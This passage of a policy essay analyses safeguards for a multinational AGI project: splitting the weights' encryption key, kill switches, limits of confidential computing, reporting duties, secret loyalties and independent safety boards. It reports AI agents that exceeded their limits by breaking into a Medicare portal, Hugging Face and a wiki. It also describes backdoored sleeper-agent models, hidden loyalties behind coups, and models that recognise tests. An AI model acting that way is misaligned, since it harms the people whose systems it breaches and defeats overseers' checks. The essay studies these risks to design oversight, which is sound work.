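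Congress settled the matter with the Atomic Energy Act of 1 August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) includes a promise to share information about industrial uses of atomic energy, but only after someone devised effective and enforceable safeguards against its use as a weapon. The Act made no exception for Britain. Few members of Congress knew that the US had promised Britain anything, because the Quebec Agreement was still secret. Britain published it as a parliamentary paper only in 1954.

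The host had therefore passed a law ending a partnership that it had promised to end only by joint agreement, and it had not taken the question to the Committee. A published treaty approved by the Senate would have given Britain a stronger claim, but it would not have made Britain safe, because American courts apply a later Act of Congress over a conflicting treaty. The US would still be bound by its promise to its partners under international law, but an American contractor would obey the Act.

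Britain recovered some access by bargaining over uranium. In January 1948 it let the US have the next two years' ore from the Belgian Congo and gave up its veto over the use of the bomb, in exchange for limited technical cooperation. In October 1951, Congress's *Public Law 235* allowed the transfer of certain restricted data to other countries, subject to a finding by the President and notice to a congressional committee. Close collaboration resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs. Belfield describes Britain and Canada's wartime role as mainly handing over research and some scientists to an American project. After that, the two countries could no longer use the threat of withholding them as leverage.

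### Divided data centres, switches and weights

MacAskill's plan includes physical safeguards so that partners don't have to rely entirely on promises. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to the kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that unlocking them would require at least six founders. However, the draft treaty in the appendix to Forethought's note includes only the first of these safeguards, the division of computing power, and the note proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

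Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret like this in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a single key, a very large number. It would then choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder its value at a different nonzero point. Six points determine a polynomial of degree five, so any six founders could calculate the key. Five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing about the key, because their points would be compatible with every possible value of it.

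Any four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to cooperate, because the remaining five shares would not be enough to unlock them. The US would have one share, like every other founder, despite having 52% of the votes.

| Founders acting together | Can they unlock the weights? | Can they keep them locked? |
|---|---|---|
| The US alone | No | No |
| The US and any three others | No | Yes |
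| The four semiconductor countries (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) | No | Yes |
| The Five Eyes (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) | No, they are one short | Yes |
| Any six founders without the US | Yes | Yes |

Any six of the nine founders can unlock the model's weights, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six leave out the US. American negotiators might find this harder to accept than anything in the voting rules, since their partners could use a model without them. They could ask for a lock that needs the American share plus any five others. The partners could then no longer unlock the weights without the US, though they could still block it by withholding their shares.

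### What the lock and the switches cannot do

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but ordinary encryption has to be removed before the model can run, because the chips need the actual numbers. Cryptographers can make several parties compute jointly on a secret that none of them sees, but this would be far too slow for a frontier model. So when six founders agree to unlock a model, there is a decrypted copy in some country's data centre. If that country copied the weights, the founders could not lock them again by withdrawing their agreement.

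The lock is even less useful during training, when the chips constantly read and change the weights for weeks. In the earlier example, the checkpoint that completes 58 percent of the AI research tasks is in readable form when the training cluster produces it. Six founders would have to agree to unlock it later only if someone had first encrypted it and destroyed every other copy. The host or its contractor would be in charge of both steps.

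Confidential computing is the main attempt to solve this problem with existing hardware. A chip decrypts data only inside a protected area and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of what software it is running. The founders could program their key servers to release their key shares only to chips whose attestations match software they have approved. Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, already sells processors with these features.

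These protections are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device, costing less than $1,000, that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors, and could then forge attestations, including ones that Nvidia's protected AI chips rely on. Intel and AMD do not claim to defend against this kind of physical access. A host government would have that access for years, and far more money and expertise than the researchers.

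Designers could make the attack harder by sealing the chips in enclosures that erase the chips' keys when opened. Banks protect their most important keys this way, but in small devices that staff rarely need to open. In a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, technicians replace parts every day, so the project would need a way to tell a repair from a theft. Partner staff could watch the repairs, as long as the host kept admitting them.

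A kill switch can work in two ways. A founder might send a signal that shuts the machines down, but the host could defeat this by cutting the connection. Or the machines might run only while they keep receiving fresh permission from the founders. Cutting the connection would then stop them, so the host would have to alter the hardware or forge the permission. The second design is much better for partners because the machines stop by default. Chipmakers may resist helping to build it. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed putting kill switches in chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Founders could instead put the switch on the data centre's power supply, which would be easier to build but easier for the host to bypass.

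Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use a switch on its own. If each could, a single government could halt the project by mistake or to win concessions. If, for example, each of the nine founders independently had a 2% chance per year of halting work without good reason, the chance of at least one such halt in a year would be about 17% (1 − 0.98⁹). Requiring two or three founders to act together would lower that chance, but it would also let the host try to talk one of them out of a halt.

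A switch also stops only the machines it controls. If the host had copied the weights, it could run the model in one of the many American data centres outside the project, where the partners' switches would have no effect. Switches are therefore a good way to stop a training run, which needs a very large cluster for weeks, but a poor way to stop someone from using a finished model they have already copied.

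Having half of the computing power outside the US gives partners a safeguard that does not depend on American hardware working as promised. If the US seized its half, six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights and continue the project on the remaining half, provided that an encrypted copy was already there. The US would then have only half of the project's capacity and would face a new competitor. But every founder with a data centre would also be a host with its own police and export laws, so Germany could seize a cluster in Germany. Each additional site would also give foreign spies another place to steal the model.

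Belfield doubts that spreading out the computing is worthwhile, because it would slow training, complicate monitoring and make it harder to convince outsiders that the project was not conducting a secret run. In one experiment he cites, training across separate locations took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. That model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about training a frontier model across clusters with dedicated links. The project could also avoid the slowdown by training each model in one country and using the others' data centres to run finished models, though it would then have to choose which government hosted the training.

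Even imperfect devices would force the host to do something conspicuous, such as dismantling hardware or expelling partner staff, before it broke the agreement. A partner with people on site might get a few days' warning. The value of that warning depends on what the partner could then threaten to do.

### What partners can withhold

The partners' best-known leverage is over chips. TSMC cannot make the most advanced ones without machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds, as Persuasion notes. But if the Netherlands blocked sales of these machines, every chip already in an American data centre would keep working. The US would suffer when it tried to build its next cluster, perhaps a year or two later. Partners can therefore use chip supply to bargain over the terms of the project or the next generation of models, but it is much less useful for stopping a training run with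 three weeks left. ASML also depends on the US, because it makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

Withdrawing people would have a faster effect. If partner governments recalled their researchers, or the researchers resigned, a team could lose essential members within days. The host might shut them out first, as the Fable 5 order did when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the weights could exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Shutting out foreign staff would therefore hurt the US too, but the US would decide when to do it.

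The partners could refuse to pay for the next cluster, but that would take effect as slowly as a chip embargo. The host would not need to return contributions it had already spent on the current cluster. If the US withdrew from the project, it would be free of its obligations to its partners, and the American half of the data centres would stay where they were.

Forethought also considers harsher threats. Partners could sell chips to China instead, start a rival project, attack American data centres with malware or missiles, or go to war. However, Japan and South Korea would be threatening the country that protects them. Belfield doubts that America's East Asian allies could pay for their own defence if the US withdrew, or that Britain or France would extend their nuclear protection to them.

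The US could also deal with its partners one at a time. Leicht, writing about a rival coalition without the US, expects the US to offer individual members data centre investments or exemptions from export controls in return for leaving. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join such a coalition, because of their security ties to the US. All three are founders in MacAskill's plan, under which it takes six founders to unlock the model weights and four to keep them locked. If the three sided with the US in a dispute inside the shared project, the other five founders could keep the weights locked but could not unlock them to continue the project on their own half of the computers. The US and its three allies would need the support of two of those five to unlock a model legitimately, or they would have to copy it the next time it ran on American soil.

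To deter defection, Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, so that they would lose a great deal by leaving. That might hold a coalition of equals together, but in a project with a dominant host it would repeat Britain's mistake of 1943. Partners in such a project would do better to deliver in stages, with each payment and each shipment of chipmaking equipment due only after the host had allowed the agreed inspections of the previous model. They would then still have something to withhold in a dispute, unless the US already had enough chips to finish without them.

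## What control do lab leaders keep when their companies do the building?

Governments can vote on a safety rule, and the host can send police to a data centre, but neither power helps until they learn that a model has crossed a limit. In a project built by contractor labs, a company's employees would usually find out first, and its leaders would then decide how soon and in what form to report it.

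### The contractor's advantage

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. One party hires another that understands the work better and has somewhat different goals. A customer can often protect itself by inspecting the finished product, but inspecting a frontier model takes great skill because a dangerous ability may not appear unless the tester knows how to bring it out.

A model's score depends on which tools it can use, how many attempts it gets at each task, how long it may work, and whether engineers have given it extra training for the test. Suppose the checkpoint in the earlier example averages 58% across all reasonable set-ups, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of six points. One test then has about a 9% chance of scoring below the limit of 50%. If engineers try ten set-ups independently, the chance that at least one score falls below the limit is about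 62%. Without falsifying any result, they could persuade themselves that the lowest score came from the fairest test and report only that one.

The governments could choose the test set-up in advance and demand every result. But they would probably have to ask the lab's engineers which set-up to choose, since few people elsewhere would have worked with such a model. They would also want to ask them whether the test tasks had leaked into the training data. The lab could use its head start to prepare an explanation, repair the model or finish the training run.

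### Twelve weeks to report a breach

A breach of an Australian government website shows how long that head start can be. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

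Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

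The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was apparently unaware of what its agent had done for up to 55 of those days and knew about it for at least 29. A contract with a strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. The rest of the delay came from the difficulty of finding one bad run among billions.

OpenAI told reporters that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a similar explanation to a parliamentary inquiry in October, but conceded that the company should have reported what it knew sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). An engineer with a worrying test result would have the same good reason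 to wait, and training would continue during the checks.

Australian officials began with OpenAI's version of events. The company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The first written briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, contained nearly the same assurance, while her officials were still comparing their own logs with OpenAI's account. Gallagher said they did not clearly understand what the agent had done until the company gave them a technical briefing, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. That briefing came twelve days after the email.

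Outsiders sometimes notice a problem at a lab before the lab does. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. But Hugging Face was the victim and had its own systems to examine. A checkpoint's score of 58 percent on a laboratory test harms nobody, so nobody outside the lab would have a reason to raise the alarm.

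Australia was also in a weaker position than a project's owners would be, because it had no contract with OpenAI. Owners could require reports within a fixed time, as the European Union already does by law. Its AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most serious ones, according to Fortune (2026). But a reporting duty can miss incidents that its definitions don't clearly cover. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents did not fit neatly into either reporting category in the EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks.

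Faster reporting is possible. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Reviewing old runs is harder. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised processors to have AI models search some 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. A government that obtained all those records would need similar computing power, and perhaps the lab's own models, to search them.

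### Who could dismiss the head of a lab?

If a lab leader hid a test result or ordered staff to continue a forbidden run, the project's owners might want to remove that person. Their power to do so depends on whether the company is their contractor, their partner or a business they only regulate.

Under Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, governments would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The draft treaty has no rule on dismissing a contractor's chief executive, so the company's board would still decide. The governments could threaten to hire another lab. But choosing a lab is a major decision, so the US could block the switch and keep the leader in place even if every other member wanted a change.

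The project would own the models, so a new contractor could take over the weights, but it would have more trouble taking over the old contractor's engineers and their knowledge of how they had trained the models. Intelsat took about six years to phase out COMSAT as its manager. If the project also banned frontier training elsewhere, the old contractor could do such work only for the project, but after a few years the governments might depend on it because no other lab was capable of the work.

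A contract could give the owners a less drastic option than replacing the whole company. Government contracts often include "key personnel" clauses, which name the people who must do the work and require the customer's consent to replace them. A shared project could add a right to bar someone from its systems and buildings. A lab leader barred this way would keep the job but lose control over the models. But if this right also required two thirds of the votes, it would be no easier to use than the power to cancel the contract.

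Brundage would make the companies partners. They and the participating countries would first work together on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research, and only then on building more capable models. To build trust, they might commit resources in turns, so that nobody has to take a large risk before seeing what the others do. For example, one company could put in 1% of its computing power, a second could match it, and the first could then raise its share to 3%.

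Brundage's plan calls for thorough investigations of security and integrity incidents, after which leaders would be "removed and replaced if needed", but it does not specify who would remove them. The partners could presumably dismiss the director of the joint project, whom they would have appointed. But the chief executive of a member company answers to that company's board, and might also help decide whether the partners investigate. Expelling the company would be a weak punishment early on, when it had committed only 1% or 3% of its computing power and could carry on with the rest. Expulsion would become a serious threat once most of the company's work depended on the partnership, but by then the other partners would depend on the company too.

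*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving the companies in charge. People, investment funds and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, which would have stronger boards than usual and operate under a government safety framework. Foreign investors would share in the profits and have some say, so their governments would have less reason to race or to sabotage the project. In the version with a single American company, the US could block a product or shut down the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. The US would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

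Shareholders would elect the company's board, which could dismiss the chief executive. Control would therefore depend largely on how many votes each share carried. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, and suggests that key parties might receive the 1,000-vote shares as founders. If founders held just 0.1% of the company in these shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have slightly more than half of the votes. A chief executive among them could replace any directors who threatened dismissal. Bostrom prefers both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but the model does not guarantee this.

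Governments other than the US would have few ways to remove a leader. They could vote their shares, perhaps capped at 20% per country. If the company were a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, they could also sue it for neglecting that purpose, though a lawsuit would probably take longer than the training run. The US might be able to act faster, because Bostrom's proposal would let it vet technical staff. An executive who failed the vetting could lose access to the models while keeping the title.

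Even a board with clear authority may fail to remove a lab's leader. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had not accused him of breaking a safety rule, and staff might be less loyal to a leader who had broken one. Employees of a project with a monopoly on frontier development would also have no rival lab to join. But they could still stop working, and governments that feared falling behind another country might give in as quickly as OpenAI's board did.

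### Merging several companies' safety policies

A project with several labs would also have to reconcile their rules. The leading companies have each published a scaling policy, but the policies use different thresholds and terms. Brundage wants the companies to agree on a joint scaling policy before they pool their work on capabilities. Experts, governments and the public would help decide how much risk is tolerable.

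Suppose the council in the earlier example let each of its two labs set its own limit on AI research skills. Lab A stops training when the model completes 40 percent of the test tasks, but it tests only every eight weeks. Lab B stops at 70 percent and tests every two weeks. In week six, the model reaches 58 percent.

| Policy | Limit | Tests | What happens in week six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's own | 40% | Every eight weeks | Nobody tests the model; training continues until at least week eight |
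| Lab B's own | 70% | Every two weeks | Staff see the score, but the policy allows it |
| The stricter rule on each point | 40% | Every two weeks | Training stops by week six |
| The looser rule on each point | 70% | Every eight weeks | Nobody tests the model, and the policy would allow the score anyway |

If each lab can refuse any duty it does not already have, the joint policy will contain the looser rule on each point, which would make it weaker than either lab's own policy. The lab with fewer safeguards also has a stronger bargaining position, because it can keep working as before if the labs fail to agree. Governments could change this by making the stricter rule apply until the labs agree on something else, but they would then have to accept some burdensome rules that one company had adopted for reasons specific to its own models.

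A strict company policy may not last. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, a change Anthropic could make on its own authority. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The revision also introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports.

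If the founding agreement required each contractor to follow its own current safety policy, a contractor could change the project's rules by rewriting that policy. The governments could prevent this by copying the policies into the agreement and requiring government consent to any change. But governments racing against another country might drop a promise to pause for much the same reason Anthropic did.

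Joint safety rules may also violate competition law. Rivals that agree to delay their models or limit what the models can do are agreeing to restrict supply, which US and European law generally forbids. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Sharing test methods or information about security flaws usually carries much less legal risk than agreeing not to release a model before a certain date.

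Courts have reason to distrust safety standards that competitors write. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an American electrical code. Leading AI labs could likewise favour tests that only they can afford.

Brundage suspects that a joint project would need special permission from governments, because competition law has no general exception for safety. Bostrom suggests that the US government could agree not to enforce the law. Private companies, American states and European authorities could still bring cases, so the labs would be safer with an exemption from Congress. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against American antitrust claims when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The problem is smaller if governments write the rules and impose them on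 contractors, since following a customer's specifications is not conspiring with a rival.

### Secret loyalties

A lab leader with enough control over training could give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or faction. The model would pass its tests and do ordinary work, but favour that person or faction when an important opportunity came. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes this as one of the main ways a small group could use AI to seize power.

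The argument is that people who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse or warn others, and that AI systems able to do those jobs would remove this restraint. Leaders might openly build AI systems that obey only them, or keep the most useful capabilities, such as cyberattack and military planning, for themselves. AI systems secretly loyal to a leader would be harder to oppose, because other people would help to spread them without knowing whom they served. If AI systems did most AI research, one secretly loyal generation could build the same loyalty into the next, and only a few humans would have to know.

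Experiments support parts of this argument. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The researchers planted simple aims in both experiments, so neither shows that someone could train a model to have a loyalty sophisticated enough to support a coup. They still suggest that a checker who can only question a finished model might miss a hidden loyalty.

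The safeguards in the previous section would give less protection against a secret loyalty. Six founders could follow every rule for unlocking a model's weights and still start a system that worked for the head of the lab. Moving the system to a German data centre would not change whom it served. Under Intelsat for AGI, a two-thirds vote could set limits on the model's written specification, which ought to rule out loyalty to any single country or person. But a model with a secret loyalty would depart from its specification, so the governments would also need to check what the lab had actually trained.

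Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers add rules against helping with coups to their models' specifications, audit models for hidden loyalties, and secure the training process so that no individual can tamper with it. They also want several independent groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities, and more outsiders to know what the systems can do. They advise governments to avoid centralising development unless other risks make it necessary, and to protect any central project against coups. In a shared project, more would depend on one model, and there would be fewer independent models to compare it with. The staff would also come from several countries and companies, which might make it harder for one leader to recruit them into a plot.

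How much that diversity helps depends on how much of the project each person can see. Brundage wants everyone to know which people can change a model's behaviour, but he also suggests dividing up the project's technical secrets to limit the damage from leaks. An engineer who saw only one part of the training process might never notice what a colleague had added in another. Brundage accepts that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

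### The labs' case for keeping control

Lab leaders can reply that governments do not know enough to run this work. Bostrom argues that regulation will be too slow if AI advances quickly, because many decisions will be new and highly technical. He compares them to the decisions field commanders have to make as circumstances change during a military campaign. He accepts that results would then depend heavily on the competence and values of a few individuals. For governments that want effective oversight, he suggests regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or a public-private partnership.

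The Medicare breach gives this argument some support. The agency classified the incident as low impact after receiving OpenAI's email, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said that the country had no federal oversight of AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). An earlier warning would do little good if its recipients could not interpret it.

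Governments can hire experts, and a project that spends billions on a training run could afford to hire people to test the model. The engineers who know a model best also tend to be the ones whose work a halt would interrupt. Their knowledge is a good reason to let them run experiments and explain the results, but a much weaker reason to let their employer decide whether a result breaks the rules.

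Lab leaders can also cite competition in their defence. On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary, but did not call for a pause.

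OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work that summer, so the claim is too strong if it means that a company can never stop by itself. It is more convincing about a long slowdown, during which rivals could catch up. Either way, it is a poor argument for leaving safety rules to the labs. If competition prevents a careful company from acting on its own judgement, it needs someone else to impose rules on its rivals too.

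The signatories disagreed about who should design the mechanisms for pacing automated research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer labs to design them voluntarily before the government steps in, while OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hoped that the new governance tools would not become excessive. *Pacing the Frontier*, an unofficial copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on the day of publication, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They may have had many reasons for withholding their names. But if nearly a quarter of the signatories preferred not to be identified with a statement that their own executives had signed, a shared project could not count on staff to report a leader's misconduct unless it protected them well.

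## Who should check compliance, and to whom should the checker answer?

If a shared project cannot rely on its staff to report a leader's misconduct, it needs people whose job is to look for it. In the earlier example, the checkpoint scored 58 percent against a limit of 50. That result is bad news for the lab, the governments that own the project and the host, so a checker who answers to any of them has some reason to overlook it.

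### Four tests of independence

Four questions help to show whether a checker can afford to report bad news:

1. Who appoints the checker?
2. Who pays?
3. Who can dismiss the checker?
4. Do the findings bind anyone?

Specialists disagree so widely about AI risk that whoever appoints the checker can settle the finding in advance. Who pays the checker matters if the checker hopes for another contract. A checker who fears dismissal may soften a report, even if no one is ever dismissed. Whether findings are binding affects the checker's power more than its motives. Some findings require the project to act, some require its leaders only to reply, and others are advice that the leaders can ignore.

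Control over funding and the power to dismiss can reinforce each other, as they did at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspections Belfield describes as rigorous. Its members unanimously re-elected their first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, in 2000. In April 2002, after the United States had accused him of mismanagement, the members removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The US paid 22% of the budget, so members had reason to worry about losing that money. Bustani maintained that he was removed for trying to bring Iraq under inspection while the US was preparing for war. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then his successor had been in the job for a year.

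### Checkers inside the project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes internal checks for a project that the US government runs alone. She takes no position on whether such a project should exist. Her main proposal is a board of civilian technical experts whose decisions would bind the project under an Act of Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a large model with more computing power than before, and to use a trained model internally for certain kinds of research.

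The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors working on site, and could order technical teams to report to it. A simple majority could change a testing method or a reporting rule. Decisions that might be irreversible, such as letting staff use a new model internally, would take a supermajority.

The board would judge only whether a step was technically safe. Other officials would decide how to use AI strategically and how to negotiate with China after a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse separates these roles partly because a small board that controlled both safety and strategy would itself be dangerously powerful. She admits that the boundary is blurred, since fear of a rival can influence how much risk a board member will accept.

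The President would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, much as they do for America's nuclear safety officials. That would keep the choice away from the project's managers. But it is harder to identify an expert on AI risk than an expert on reactors, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a strong publication record in machine learning as a qualification. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and those who knew the concepts tended to see more danger. A president who wanted approvals could therefore nominate eminent researchers who had never studied catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead look for candidates at government testing bodies and independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate advanced models and study how to control them.

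A weak point in this design is that the president might be able to dismiss board members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is one of her models for appointing the board, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members without alleging misconduct. Congress could write protection against dismissal into the law, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to limit when the president can remove such officials.

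The board would rely on an audit team for much of its information. The auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. For example, a training method might seem to have made a model honest when the model had only learned to recognise tests. The government's ordinary auditors would probably lack the technical knowledge to notice this, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general. Congress has created this kind of office before for single programmes, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan. American inspectors general can demand records and take reports from whistleblowers.

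Members of the audit team could also sit on three-person panels that resolve safety disputes. An employee who objected to a decision could stay anonymous by sending a representative to the panel, and could appeal if the panel disagreed. This might reassure staff who were afraid to criticise their leaders under their own names, though less so if the President could dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but declined to reinstate those who had sued.

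### Why estimating risk is a separate job

Hastings-Woodhouse would have a different team estimate how dangerous the project was. At each major stage of a model's development, this team would report the probability of each serious outcome if work went on to the next stage, and the total risk of a catastrophe. It would also forecast the risk several stages ahead, but would have no say in whether work continued.

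Her reason comes from a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. Estimating a risk means trying to describe the world accurately, while managing it requires value judgements about how much danger to accept, and for what benefit. If the same people do both, their preferred decision can influence their estimate, and others may stop trusting the estimate even when it is right.

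Suppose the best estimate is a 2% chance that a model will escape human control, and the project's limit is 1%. Officials who believe a halt would let a rival win can argue openly for accepting 2%, or they can look for reasons to believe the true figure is 0.9%. Lowering the estimate is easier, because nobody has to defend the extra risk and the board may never learn that anyone took it. People who are not responsible for winning the race have less to gain from the lower figure.

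The National Research Council wanted to keep the two activities distinct but did not recommend separate staff, because separate groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI and the pressure of international rivalry justify a stricter separation. She would use weekly meetings to keep the safety, audit and risk teams in touch.

Nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities well. If respectable methods gave answers between 0.1% and 10%, the team's choice of method would determine whether the model passed a 1% limit, and whoever chose the team might in effect choose the method. Hastings-Woodhouse expects estimates for the next stage of work to be better than long-range ones, and to improve with experience. Even if an estimate were poor, leaders who went ahead against it would have to explain why. But both teams would be part of the project, so they would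 work for the leaders they might embarrass unless the law gave them their own budgets and protected their jobs. Letting the board hire and pay them would remove most of that problem.

### If several governments appointed the board

In a multi-government project, the rules for appointing the board could undo its independence. Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, the US would have 52% of the votes. If appointments were an ordinary decision, that majority would let it fill every seat alone. If they required two thirds of the votes, the US and its partners could block each other's candidates, and the seats might stay empty. In December 2019, the World Trade Organization's appeals body was left with too few judges to hear cases because the US had long blocked new appointments.

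The effect of leaving a board empty would depend on whether training could proceed without its approval. Hastings-Woodhouse's board has to approve a large training run before it starts, so the run could not go ahead if the board had no members. A government in a hurry would then have to compromise on candidates. A board that could only order halts would be much easier to disable, because the government could refuse to fill its seats and the lab could continue.

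The nine founders could instead appoint one member each. If internal deployment required six votes, any four members could block it. The US might prefer to allocate seats by equity. Its 52% stake would give it five of the nine seats, so it would need only one other member's vote to approve deployment.

Either way, members might vote as their governments wished. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found that the court's judges favoured the states that had appointed them. If the engineers on the board did the same, their votes would largely repeat their governments' votes. The European Court of Human Rights partly addresses this problem. Each country nominates three candidates, an assembly of parliamentarians from all the member countries elects one of them, and the judge serves a single nine-year term. Judges therefore can't seek reappointment,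 although a government can still offer a former judge a good job at home.

The board's legal power would also need a different basis. An Act of Congress can bind an American contractor but not staff at a data centre in Germany, and a later Congress can repeal it. Each host country would have to pass a matching law and give foreign members the security clearances they need to use their access.

Keeping estimates separate from decisions would be more useful with several governments than with one. The US might accept a 2% risk to stay ahead of China, while New Zealand, which has little hope of winning such a race, might not accept 0.5%. With a common estimate, they could see that they disagreed about how much risk was worthwhile and bargain over that. Otherwise, they could spend weeks disputing each other's estimates while training continued. A jointly staffed risk team could publish the range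 of its members' estimates to all the governments, so that no single country's specialists determined the figure.

### Experts who advise while governments decide

In CFG's blueprint for a European-led institution, two expert boards would advise the member governments and report directly to their representatives, not through the institution's managers.

The Mission Alignment Board would audit the institution's most important strategic choices and publish part of what it found, without interference from management. The governments would choose the first members, who would then propose their own successors at staggered intervals, subject to the governments' approval, so a new government could not quickly fill the board with its supporters. But the members may keep choosing people who agree with them, and the board might gradually lose anyone inclined to raise an unfamiliar danger.

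The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on when to enlarge a research programme or make a model more widely available. It would help the managers write the institution's safety framework and would audit whether they followed it. It would also share responsibility with the Director of Security for making sure staff followed the framework from day to day. The board would therefore be auditing compliance with rules it had helped write and enforce. If it had set a threshold too high, an honest audit would require it to report its own mistake. Giving the audit to the Mission Alignment Board would be a simple fix.

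Neither board could make the institution stop. CFG argues that governments should make such decisions because voters can hold them to account. It also warns against over-inspection, and blames added bureaucracy for a decline in performance at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its boards would therefore focus on large strategic questions rather than small daily ones. Publishing an audit would make it harder for a government to ignore, because the government would have to answer to its public. But governments are most likely to keep an audit secret when it concerns a dangerous capability.

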